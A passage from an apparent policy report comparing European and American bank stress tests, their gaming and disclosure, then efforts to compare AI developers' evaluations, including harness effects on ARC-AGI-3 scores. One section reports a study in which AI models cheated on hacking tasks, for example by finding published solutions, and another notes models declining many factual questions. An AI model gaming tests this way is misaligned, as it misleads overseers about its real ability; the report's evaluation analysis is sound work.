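expected loss = 0.3615 × 0.40 = about 14.5 percent

The hypothetical bank would therefore set aside about €1.2 billion for the €8.3 billion of Greek bonds in its banking book. Across all ninety banks, provisions for government debt came to only €11.5 billion, 3 percent of the provisions for all loans and bonds. In March 2012, within the period the test covered, Greece restructured its debt and private holders gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

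An official test could hardly have assumed such a loss in July 2011. The European Banking Authority described its scenario as consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. A default scenario would have suggested that an EU agency doubted that commitment. This constraint was much more serious than any American supervisors had faced in 2009, because few people then feared that the US government would default.

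### Capital definitions and the assumed recession

The 2010 test used a 6 percent Tier 1 capital threshold, but national supervisors defined Tier 1 differently, so two banks with the same ratio might not have been equally strong. Tier 1 also included hybrids, securities that are part debt and part equity and often absorb losses less reliably than common shares. In 2011 the EBA set a single definition, core Tier 1, which excluded privately held hybrids but still counted government support.

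The banks' Tier 1 capital was 17 percent larger than their core Tier 1 capital, so for an average bank a 6 percent Tier 1 ratio was equivalent to a core ratio of about 5.1 percent. The new pass mark, a core ratio of 5 percent, was therefore no harder for the average bank to meet. It was harder for banks that relied on hybrids, and it made the results more comparable.

The denominator of the capital ratio, risk-weighted assets, remained a problem. The 2009 US test had used the same fixed risk weights for every bank, but fifty-nine of the ninety European banks could use their own approved models to weight at least some of their assets. Suppose two banks each have €3 billion of capital and identical loan portfolios of €100 billion. If one bank's model weights the loans at 50 percent and the other's at 35 percent, their capital ratios are 6 percent and 8.6 percent.

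Critics also called the scenarios mild. In the adverse scenario of 2010, the EU economy stood still for a year and then shrank by 0.4 percent, after an actual fall of 4.2 percent in 2009. The 2011 scenario was somewhat harsher. But *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* measures each growth shock against normal variation in two-year growth and finds that the American shock was the mildest. It was 1.0 standard deviation below the baseline, compared with 1.3 for Europe in 2010 and 1.5 in 2011.

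How the banks and supervisors applied the scenario probably mattered more. European banks in 2010 projected two-year losses of 4.4 percent on corporate loans and 2.1 percent on household and other retail loans. The American supervisors had expected 5 to 8 percent on business loans and far more on many types of consumer loan. Riskier borrowing by American households explains some of the difference. But the European banks also assumed that a second recession would reduce their annual income before loan losses by only 4 to 7 percent from its 2009 level. In the 2011 test, the equivalent fall was 28 percent.

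### The Irish banks

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the July 2010 test, with Tier 1 ratios of 6.5 and 7.1 percent at the end of the toughest scenario. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts and was paying for their losses, and in November it asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help. It received loans of €67.5 billion. The two banks turned out to need much more capital, and the Irish government provided most of it.

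The 2011 test gives an idea of how much the 2010 test missed. Without new capital, the three Irish banks in the 2011 test would have ended the adverse scenario with an average core Tier 1 ratio of −0.1 percent, meaning that losses would have used up all their core capital. With the capital that Ireland had arranged by April, the ratio was 9.8 percent. The two tests used different scenarios and definitions of capital, and Ireland's economy had worsened in between, so only part of the difference between their results reflects bad estimates in 2010.

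### Dexia

Dexia, a French and Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, did very well in the July 2011 test. Its core Tier 1 ratio fell from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, and only eight banks ended with a higher ratio, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Belgium's central bank said it "fully acknowledges the outcomes" (National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*).

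Less than twelve weeks later Dexia was close to collapse. It had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing as they grew more worried about government debt. In October the Belgian state agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and governments guaranteed much of the rest of the group's borrowing. Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011, partly because of the break-up, and needed another €5.5 billion from France and Belgium in 2012 (Reuters' *Belgian central bank clears two banks after failing ECB test*). The 2011 loss equalled about 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

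The test had two gaps that mattered for Dexia. It assumed small losses on government bonds, and it included higher funding costs for banks but not a sudden loss of funding. The American test had left that out too, but in 2009 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already lending to the banks or guaranteeing their debt.

The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). This is a weak defence, because investors in July were most worried about such a deterioration. The EBA had at least warned in its report that this could hurt banks' funding. Its chairman, Andrea Enria, was franker than the Commission and told a parliamentary committee that "we did not manage to reassure markets on the solidity of European banks" (City AM's *Regulator admits bank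 stress tests failed on sovereign debt*). He blamed the treatment of government debt in particular.

On 26 October EU governments agreed to a new exercise for 71 banks. It valued their government bonds at market prices and required a core Tier 1 ratio of 9 percent by the end of June 2012, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011*. In December the EBA put the combined shortfall at about €115 billion, up from €2.5 billion in July, although the new figure reflected a higher pass mark as well as lower bond prices.

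### What the 2011 test published, and how investors used it

Disclosure was the best feature of the 2011 test. Supervisors released about 3,400 figures for each bank (Petrella and Resti 2013, *Supervisors as information producers*), while the American agencies had published a few dozen. The European data included each bank's holdings of every EU government's debt, by maturity, so analysts who disagreed with the official treatment of that debt could substitute their own.

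Suppose a bank ends the adverse scenario with core capital of €10.5 billion, or 7 percent of its €150 billion of risk-weighted assets. It holds €5 billion of Greek bonds and has set aside 15 percent of their value to cover losses. An analyst who expects the bonds to lose half their value subtracts another €1.75 billion, and the ratio falls to 5.8 percent. Nobody could make the same adjustment for loans the banks had misjudged, because the published figures started from the banks' own valuations.

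Petrella and Resti studied how bank shares moved around the release. They found that investors had not anticipated the results and treated them as relevant news. A bank's holdings of government debt seemed to affect its share price when the researchers looked only at those holdings, but not once they controlled for other characteristics. This may be because investors already had a fair idea of which banks held the bonds, partly from the 2010 results.

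Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, examined twelve American and European tests from 2010 to 2018. Shares of banks that passed tended to rise and their credit default swaps became cheaper, while shares of banks that failed fell sharply. In May 2009, by contrast, shares of banks found short of capital rose.

These studies show that investors learned about individual banks, but not that they regained confidence in the banks as a whole. European bank shares rose 2 percent on the first trading day after the 2010 results (BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010)) and were up by roughly the same amount about six months later. They fell 22 percent in the six months after the 2011 results. American financial shares had risen 19 percent in the six months after the US results of May 2009.

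### The 2014 exercise

The ECB was due to become the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and did not want to inherit hidden losses. Before that year's stress test, it organised a review of the banks' assets. Examiners and outside auditors went through samples of loan files and checked whether borrowers were paying, what the collateral was worth and whether the bank had set aside enough to cover losses. The stress test then started from the corrected figures. The US Congressional Oversight Panel had complained in 2009 that American supervisors had not done this kind of check.

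Across the EU, 24 of 123 banks fell short, by a total of €24.6 billion, before counting capital they had raised during 2014. Goldstein (2014), in *EU banks*, thought even this result too optimistic because the capital ratios were unreliable. *Banking's Final Exam* cites estimates by the economists Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen that put the shortfall at €82 billion to €176 billion, using book values and other measures of capital. Dexia, which governments were by then winding down, was €340 million short (VRT NWS's *Dexia fails ECB stress test*). Supervisors published up to 12,000 figures per bank, and *FVA, correlation, wrong-way risk* says the results "caused few ripples".

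### Comparing Europe with the United States

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Common | Common | Common |
| Who questioned the banks | Joint teams from three agencies | National supervisors | National supervisors |
| Review across banks | Subject teams using every bank's data | Checks by the committee and a meeting of supervisors | EBA-led team, three rounds |
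| Independent benchmark | Supervisors' own estimates for each bank | Default and loss rates from the ECB | EBA benchmarks, caps and floors |
| Published for each bank | A few dozen figures | Main results and government bonds | About 3,400 figures |
| Public money | One Treasury program | National funds in some countries | National funds, no joint one |

All three tests used a common template and common scenarios, so those features cannot have been enough to restore confidence. Greater disclosure or a harsher growth scenario cannot explain why the American test had a stronger effect, since Europe published far more in 2011 and the American growth scenario was the mildest of the three.

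The comparison cannot separate several explanations for the weaker effect. European supervisors had weaker independent checks and no joint backstop, and their tests largely avoided the loss investors feared most. *Banking's Final Exam* argues, as Judge does, that investors have reason to doubt a test with no money behind it, and also blames weaker economic policy in the euro area. The American economy began to recover within months of the 2009 results, while Europe's debt crisis got worse after July 2011, so even a much better European test might have disappointed. It was also harder to make a European backstop credible, because some of the governments that would have paid for it were in danger of default.

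Ireland offers a closer comparison. In March 2011 its central bank published its own test of four banks, using the EBA's adverse scenario. It hired an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, to estimate loan losses and published those estimates beside its own. It also set a higher pass mark, and EU and IMF loans were already available to fill any gap. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* counts this test as a success, although investors were slow to respond. Irish financial shares rose by almost 80 percent, from a very low base, only after an IMF review that September confirmed that the government was carrying out the plan. The scenario can't explain the better reception, since it was the EBA's. Ireland changed the checking, the pass mark and the funding together, so their effects can't be separated.

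In Spain, two consulting firms published estimates of the banks' capital needs in June 2012, but investors remained unconvinced. Confidence improved in July, when Spain signed an agreement for European loans to its banks. This supports the case for a backstop, but that summer the ECB also said it was prepared to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, which lowered borrowing costs across the euro area.

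## What happened when the US test became routine, 2011 to 2026

American supervisors ran no stress test in 2010. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation after the crisis. The law required regular tests, and the Federal Reserve has run one every year since 2011. By 2011, few investors feared the largest banks were about to collapse. The Federal Reserve came to use the test in deciding how much capital each bank must hold in ordinary times, which gave banks a permanent reason to learn how to do well on it.

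### The annual tests and the capital review

The Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank tests estimate what each bank would lose and earn in an assumed recession, and how much capital it would have left. In the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, the Federal Reserve used those estimates to judge whether each bank could afford its planned dividends and share buybacks. It also assessed how well the bank measured its risks and planned its capital. It could restrict payouts if the bank did badly on either assessment.

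Many banks had struggled to fill in the 2009 template. The Federal Reserve replaced it with regular reports, on form FR Y-14, in which banks give details of individual loans. The data for the 2013 test covered more than 350 million consumer loans and more than 200,000 commercial loans (Bernanke 2013, *Stress Testing Banks*).

With this much data, supervisors could build their own models. In 2009 they had started from the banks' estimates and corrected them. By 2013 they had more than forty models for different kinds of losses and revenue, and Bernanke said they would soon be able to estimate every bank's results independently. Federal Reserve experts who did not work on the tests checked the models. Banks still had to run the official scenarios through their own models and publish the results, so investors had two estimates to compare.

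The Federal Reserve also changed how it chose the scenario. The 2009 scenario was a more pessimistic version of the forecasts at the time. If supervisors had kept that method, the test would have been easiest in a boom, when banks tend to lend most carelessly. They now assume that unemployment peaks at 10 percent or more, however strong the economy is. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The 2009 scenario assumed a slightly smaller fall in house prices, of 27 percent.

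### How a result sets required capital

Since 2020 the test has fed directly into each bank's capital requirement through the stress capital buffer:

stress capital buffer = largest projected fall in the capital ratio + one year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent

The ratio here is common equity Tier 1, the successor to the Tier 1 common ratio of 2009. If a bank starts at 12 percent, falls to 8.6 percent in the worst quarter of the scenario, and plans dividends worth 0.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is the 3.4-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.8 percent. The 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank brings its requirement to 8.3 percent, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. A bank that falls short faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*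 explains.

If this bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, reducing the projected fall in its capital ratio by half a percentage point lowers its capital requirement by $2.5 billion. The bank can reduce the projected fall by becoming safer or by exploiting an error in the model.

The 2020 reform answered complaints that the old review was unpredictable and subjective. It ended the Federal Reserve's power to block payouts because of poor planning, and supervisors now deal with such weaknesses in ordinary examinations. In his 2025 speech, Barr said the change may have made the exercise less valuable because supervisors could no longer consider as many of a bank's particular circumstances.

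### What banks can do with a predictable test

Supervisors tried to limit how precisely banks could prepare for the test. According to *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery 2019), the Federal Reserve published its 2019 scenarios in February but applied them to balance sheets from 31 December 2018. It applied the market shock to trading positions held on 5 November 2018, a date it did not announce until March. Because both dates had already passed, banks could not change the holdings being tested.

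But a bank can prepare for next year's test if it expects a similar scenario. Barr said that in the late 2010s some banks began buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Suppose a bank pays $30 million for three-month contracts that would pay $2 billion if share prices halved. In a test that assumes such a fall, the contracts cut the bank's projected losses by nearly $2 billion. In a real recession lasting two years, the bank would have to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices. Barr said these hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks before supervisors dealt with the problem. He did not name the banks, so outsiders cannot check how much capital was involved.

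An older stress test shows what can happen when a regulator publishes its whole model. From 2002, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought or guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt, had to pass a stress test every quarter. Congress required disclosure of the model, and the regulator published the scenarios, equations and estimates in the government's official register. The test assumed mortgage losses like those in four southern states in 1983 and 1984, together with a large change in interest rates.

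The regulator had fitted its models to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and it never updated them before the government took over both companies in 2008. Flannery cites research by Scott Frame and colleagues, who found that regular updates would have revealed serious solvency problems nearly two years earlier. They attribute the lack of updates to the burden of putting model changes through public comment. That explanation is plausible, but a more determined regulator might have updated the models despite that burden.

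Publishing a model can also make banks more alike. In 2013, Bernanke gave this as a reason for keeping the full models private. Banks might stop investing in their own models and adopt the supervisors', which would make the test easier to pass but create a "model monoculture" in which every bank misses the same risks. Suppose the official model predicts that a type of property loan would lose 5 percent in a recession, while careful lenders expect 8 percent. If banks can see the official figure, they all have a reason to make more of these loans, since the loans require too little capital for their risk. In a recession, the banks would all suffer the same unexpected loss.

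Banks have responded to capital rules this way before. Older international rules required no capital for promises to lend that lasted less than a year, and banks offered many 364-day credit lines.

Evidence that the annual tests have changed bank lending is mixed. Flannery describes two studies, covering 2013 to 2015 and 2013 to 2016, that compared the Federal Reserve's projections of each bank's capital with the bank's own. Neither found that loans grew more slowly at banks where the gap was larger, as would be expected if a harsher official model discouraged lending. Cortés and colleagues found that tested banks charged small businesses more, or lent them less in places where the banks had no branches. Smaller banks made up the difference, so total lending to small businesses did not change. All this evidence comes from years when the models' equations were secret, so it cannot show how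 banks would behave once the equations were published.

Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice banks copying the official model. Under rules adopted in 2019, only the eight largest American banks must run their own version of the test every year, according to the Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test*. Most banks with less than $250 billion of assets no longer have to run one. The same reforms left most banks taking the official test only every other year.

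### Whether the results were still news

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala looked for signs that the results were becoming predictable, using eighteen banks that took the tests of 2012, 2013 and 2014. Projected losses, broken down by bank and type of loan, had a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

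These figures partly reflect size, because the biggest lenders have the biggest losses every year. Loss rates are a better guide, since they divide each loss by the amount lent. They were less predictable, but became more so for every type of loan:

| Correlation between banks' loss rates in consecutive tests | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
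| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Loans to businesses | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Some predictability is what a sound test should produce, because most banks' loans change slowly. The comparison of scenarios is more troubling. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario, each of which specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters. With so much room to differ, the two scenarios might have hurt different kinds of loan. Instead, for most banks the losses in one were almost a fixed multiple of the losses in the other. For Bank of America, the relationship was roughly

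severe loss rate = 0.65 + 1.25 × adverse loss rate

so a type of loan that lost 4 percent in the milder scenario would lose about 5.7 percent in the harsher one. Across thirty banks, a straight line like this explained 96 percent of the variation on average. The second scenario therefore added little beyond a harsher version of the first. The authors suspected that the pattern came from the testing process and did not reflect how real losses would behave. The Federal Reserve dropped the milder scenario after Congress stopped requiring it in 2018.

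Glasserman and Tangirala also checked how the shares of seventeen banks moved on the day after the 2014 results, after adjusting for the overall market move. Banks with higher projected loss rates did not do significantly worse, and neither did banks whose projected losses were higher than a simple forecast from earlier tests. This is weak evidence because it covers only seventeen banks on one day, and researchers who measured the size of price moves in either direction have found that investors do react to the annual results. The biggest surprise of 2014 was that Citigroup failed because of shortcomings in its internal processes, which the loss estimates did not cover. The 2020 reform removed that kind of failure from the test.

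Flannery reports that no bank failed the numerical part of the review from 2014 to 2018. In 2018 only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned payouts after seeing the results, and in 2019 only two of 18. Banks may have become good at predicting the test, or they may have held plenty of extra capital in case their predictions were wrong.

### What theory says about disclosure

Economic theory helps explain why publishing results can do more good in a crisis than in a calm year. In 2014 the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra reviewed the arguments and concluded that disclosure was beneficial overall, because it helps investors discipline banks, but that it had several drawbacks.

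One drawback of publishing test results is that banks may stop insuring each other. Suppose one of two banks is going to lose $10 billion, and nobody knows which. Both would benefit from agreeing to split the loss. Once a supervisor names the weak bank, the strong one has no reason to agree. Managers may also choose investments that look good in the test over those that would be worth more in the long run, and investors may overreact to a public result. If traders rely on official figures, they may do less research themselves, and supervisors would then learn less from market prices.

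Goldstein and Yaron Leitner later modelled whether a supervisor should disclose test results. When investors believe the average bank is sound, banks can share risks without disclosure, and publishing individual results makes this harder. When investors distrust the average bank, they avoid all banks, so the supervisor has to reveal enough to bring investors back. The second case resembles early 2009. The model leaves out some benefits of regular publication, such as pressure on supervisors to do the test properly.

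If supervisors publish their models, banks can learn how to change their results. Keeping the models secret makes this gaming harder, but Leitner and Basil Williams have shown that it can also discourage useful lending. A bank that cannot tell how the model will treat a sound loan may decide not to make it.

### The banks' case for publishing the models

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test and seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Bank trade associations sued it the same month. They objected that parts of the process were secret and argued that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios for public comment before using them.

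The banks' legal argument depends on the link between the test and required capital. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before imposing it. Since 2020 a secret model has in effect set part of each bank's capital requirement, and the banks say this amounts to an unpublished rule. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, said in a joint letter with other trade groups that more openness was critical to the Federal Reserve's compliance with the Act.

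The banks also have a practical case. A bank that receives an unexpectedly high buffer cannot tell whether its loans are risky or the model is wrong. Supervisors do make mistakes. In 2009, SunTrust found mathematical errors in their work. A bank that cannot predict its requirement will also hold some extra capital as a precaution instead of using it for lending.

Flannery doubts that this uncertainty does much harm, since few banks have had to change their plans after a test and the shortfalls were small. Large banks also held far more capital than required even before stress tests existed. In the late 1990s, the capital ratios of the hundred largest exceeded their requirements by an average of 75 percent. However, banks may have avoided having to change their plans by holding more capital than they needed, so the small number of changes does not prove that the uncertainty does little harm.

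Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, supported the reforms. She regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

### The case against

Barr opposed the changes in September 2025. He argued that banks already received a lot of information about the models, and that the Federal Reserve phased in important changes over two years. In his view, full publication would be like "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Banks could then look for risks that the models underestimated, and might spend less on managing their own risks. If they could predict their capital requirements exactly, they might also hold less capital above them, leaving a smaller margin for losses.

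He also expected the comments to be lopsided. Suppose a model overstates credit-card losses by $2 billion and understates property losses by $2 billion, so the total is right. Banks have a strong incentive to point out the first error but none to mention the second. If supervisors correct only the first, projected losses end up $2 billion too low, and repeating this every year would gradually weaken the test. Academics and public-interest groups can argue for higher estimates, but they lack the banks' detailed data and have less money at stake.

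Barr proposed separating the test from the capital requirement. Ordinary regulations would set the buffers at a level that kept total capital about the same, and supervisors would use the test to look for weaknesses. He thought this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models and let supervisors change them quickly and try several scenarios. The Federal Reserve would still publish each bank's results. He acknowledged that buffers set by a general formula would fit individual banks less well, and suggested special requirements for exceptional cases.

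His proposal addresses the due-process complaint better than secrecy does, but it would weaken the test's direct effect on the banks, because a bank that did badly would not automatically need more capital. Supervisors would have to be willing to act on what they found.

### The rules and results in late 2026

The Federal Reserve (2025) published its detailed proposals on 24 October 2025, including the models and the scenarios for 2026. It promised to seek comments each year on the scenarios and any important change to the models, and to answer substantive comments before changing a model. The proposal would also move the date of the balance sheets being tested to 30 September, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests*. If the proposed scenarios come out in October, a bank will be too late to alter the balance sheet that supervisors will test, but it can still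 use a published model to plan for later years.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The June test of 32 banks therefore had no effect on required capital. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that all the banks passed and that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. The projected fall in the capital ratio had already shrunk from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 points in 2025. The totals alone do not show whether the banks became safer, the scenarios became easier for them, or the banks learned to suit the test.

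The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. The rules closely follow the proposals, according to Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

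From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two results, if the bank took the test in both years. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total. With averaging, the 2024 and 2025 falls of 2.8 and 1.8 points would have given a figure of 2.3. Averaging makes planning easier and reduces the effect of random changes in the estimates, but it also delays the response to real changes. If a bank takes more risk and its projected fall rises from 3 points to 5, the average rises only to 4 in the first year.

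Bank trade groups welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thought the test was becoming too hollow to set capital requirements. Like Barr, he wanted supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and make banks correct them.

### Designing a test that banks will take again

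A repeated test is harder to game if it uses several quite different scenarios. In 2023 the Federal Reserve's main scenario was a recession with falling interest rates, although actual rates were rising quickly and the rise had already cut the value of many banks' bonds. A single scenario cannot have rates moving in both directions. Til Schuermann, who co-wrote the early account of the 2009 method, and Natasha Sarin have proposed using three to five scenarios and basing each bank's requirement on the average of its two worst results. A bank that hedged against one kind of recession would then reduce its requirement by less.

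Supervisors can also try unusual scenarios without attaching a capital requirement. The Bank of England began doing this in 2015, and the Federal Reserve has since explored several, including high inflation during a recession and the failure of large firms that trade with banks. Feldberg and Metrick (2019) argue in *Stress Tests and Policy* that supervisors in calm times should use severe scenarios to learn about new risks, inside and outside ordinary banking, and should be wary of forcing rapid changes in individual banks' capital. In a reverse stress test, supervisors specify a loss, such as three percentage points of capital, and ask each bank what could cause it. The bank has to think about its own weaknesses because it has no standard scenario to prepare for.

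Supervisors also benefit when they and the banks keep separate models, because a gap between their estimates gives supervisors something specific to investigate, as it did in 2009. A bank that adopts the official model removes that check, so supervisors have a reason to limit what they disclose about the model even when they publish detailed results. Limiting disclosure is harder to defend when the model directly sets a legal requirement. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank use test results as one input to a judgement about each bank's capital, and they publish less detail about their models than the Federal Reserve now does. Their approach makes the tests harder to game, but it gives a bank that disagrees with the judgement less to check it against.

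All this takes time from bank staff and supervisors, who also have other risks to manage. More scenarios would probably require simpler models, but these would not necessarily make the test less accurate, because a complicated model fitted to ordinary years can give precise but unreliable estimates for a severe recession.

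## Attempts to assess several AI developers on common terms, 2025 and 2026

American banks have given the Federal Reserve the same detailed data for more than a decade, so both sides of the dispute over its models start from the same figures. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have no common reporting form. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards.

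### Why the developers' own reports do not line up

Developers choose which test results to report. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its launch charts covered nine sets of tests, one of them internal to the company, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz thought the charts were somewhat selected to flatter the company, and some showed only OpenAI's own models. The charts mostly measured usefulness, but developers have much the same freedom in reporting tests of danger.

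Even the name of a model can be ambiguous. Users can often set how long a model reasons before it answers, and a longer setting costs more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals one step lower. Developers may also test an early version of a model, or one without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing the released version shows what an ordinary user could get from it. Both results are worth knowing, but there is little to learn from comparing one developer's figure for a model without safeguards with another's figure for a released model.

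Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, can matter more still. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. Another allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, its figure will be

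1 − 0.8¹⁰ = about 89 percent

for a model of exactly the same ability.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without the cheated passes, the average was 26.1 percent. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier checks of other logs had found far less cheating. Kouremetis also says that Anthropic reported near-perfect scores on a well-known hacking benchmark without checking for cheating. Strict warnings greatly reduced cheating, but four models cheated more after a warning, so the wording of the instructions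 could affect how models rank.

Lastly, developers define danger differently. Under OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, a model qualified as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent that year applied if a model could significantly help such people make or obtain weapons and also use them. A model that helped with production but not use could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. In 2009, by contrast, all nineteen banks had to meet the same thresholds of 6 and 4 percent.

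### One model with two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games published by the nonprofit ARC Prize, can depend heavily on the set-up. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, and that users complained about the model's faults. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3 percent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

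The two runs differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations with a feature the developer built for that purpose.

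| ARC-AGI-3 score, percent | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Anthropic's model leads by about eleven points on the standard harness but ranks last by the best figure available for each model. Adaptation added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so no simple correction would convert one column into the other.

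The harness also changes how much other choices affect the score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, with the lowest at the "low" setting rather than with reasoning turned off. On the adapted harness, all six scores fell between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The highest-scoring run cost about $19,000 on the adapted harness and about $26,000 on the standard one.

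OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense earlier material. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels on OpenAI's. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder thought OpenAI was right that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model, but added that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test the model by itself.

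ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Publishing both is sensible, but people still mix up the two. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, although ARC Prize had published the 62.7 percent on the same day. Anyone who compared the 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. On the standard harness, the score still rose a great deal, from 7.8 to 62.7.

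For tests of dangerous abilities, the adapted score is arguably more important, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best. But testers who adapt one model carefully and another carelessly will make the first look more dangerous. They can avoid this by holding the effort constant rather than the software, for instance by giving each model the same budget and the same number of days of a specialist's time. The 2009 supervisors did something similar when they let banks keep their own loss models but made the assumptions consistent.

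### Tests of each other's models by OpenAI and Anthropic

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used ordinary developer interfaces, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Each company also ran the tests on its own models, so each set of results compares both companies' models on the same tests.

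Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. The favourable result for o3 and o4-mini is more believable than praise for Anthropic's own models would have been, because a company has little reason to invent a result that favours a rival.

The results from OpenAI's factual questions show why common tests still need interpretation. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests, whereas o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more mistakes. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a cautious model answers 30 and gets 6 wrong, while a bold one answers 95 and gets 40 wrong. The cautious model ranks first if testers count wrong answers, but the bold one ranks first if they count right answers, with 55 to the cautious model's 24.

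Each company had more experience getting the best out of its own models than the other's, and both warned readers not to treat the results as an exact like-for-like comparison. Anthropic could not read the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI's interface hides it. All the models were already on sale, so the exercise did not examine more capable systems still inside either company. It also did not examine how the companies trained and monitored their models, and it covered only two developers, which had chosen each other.

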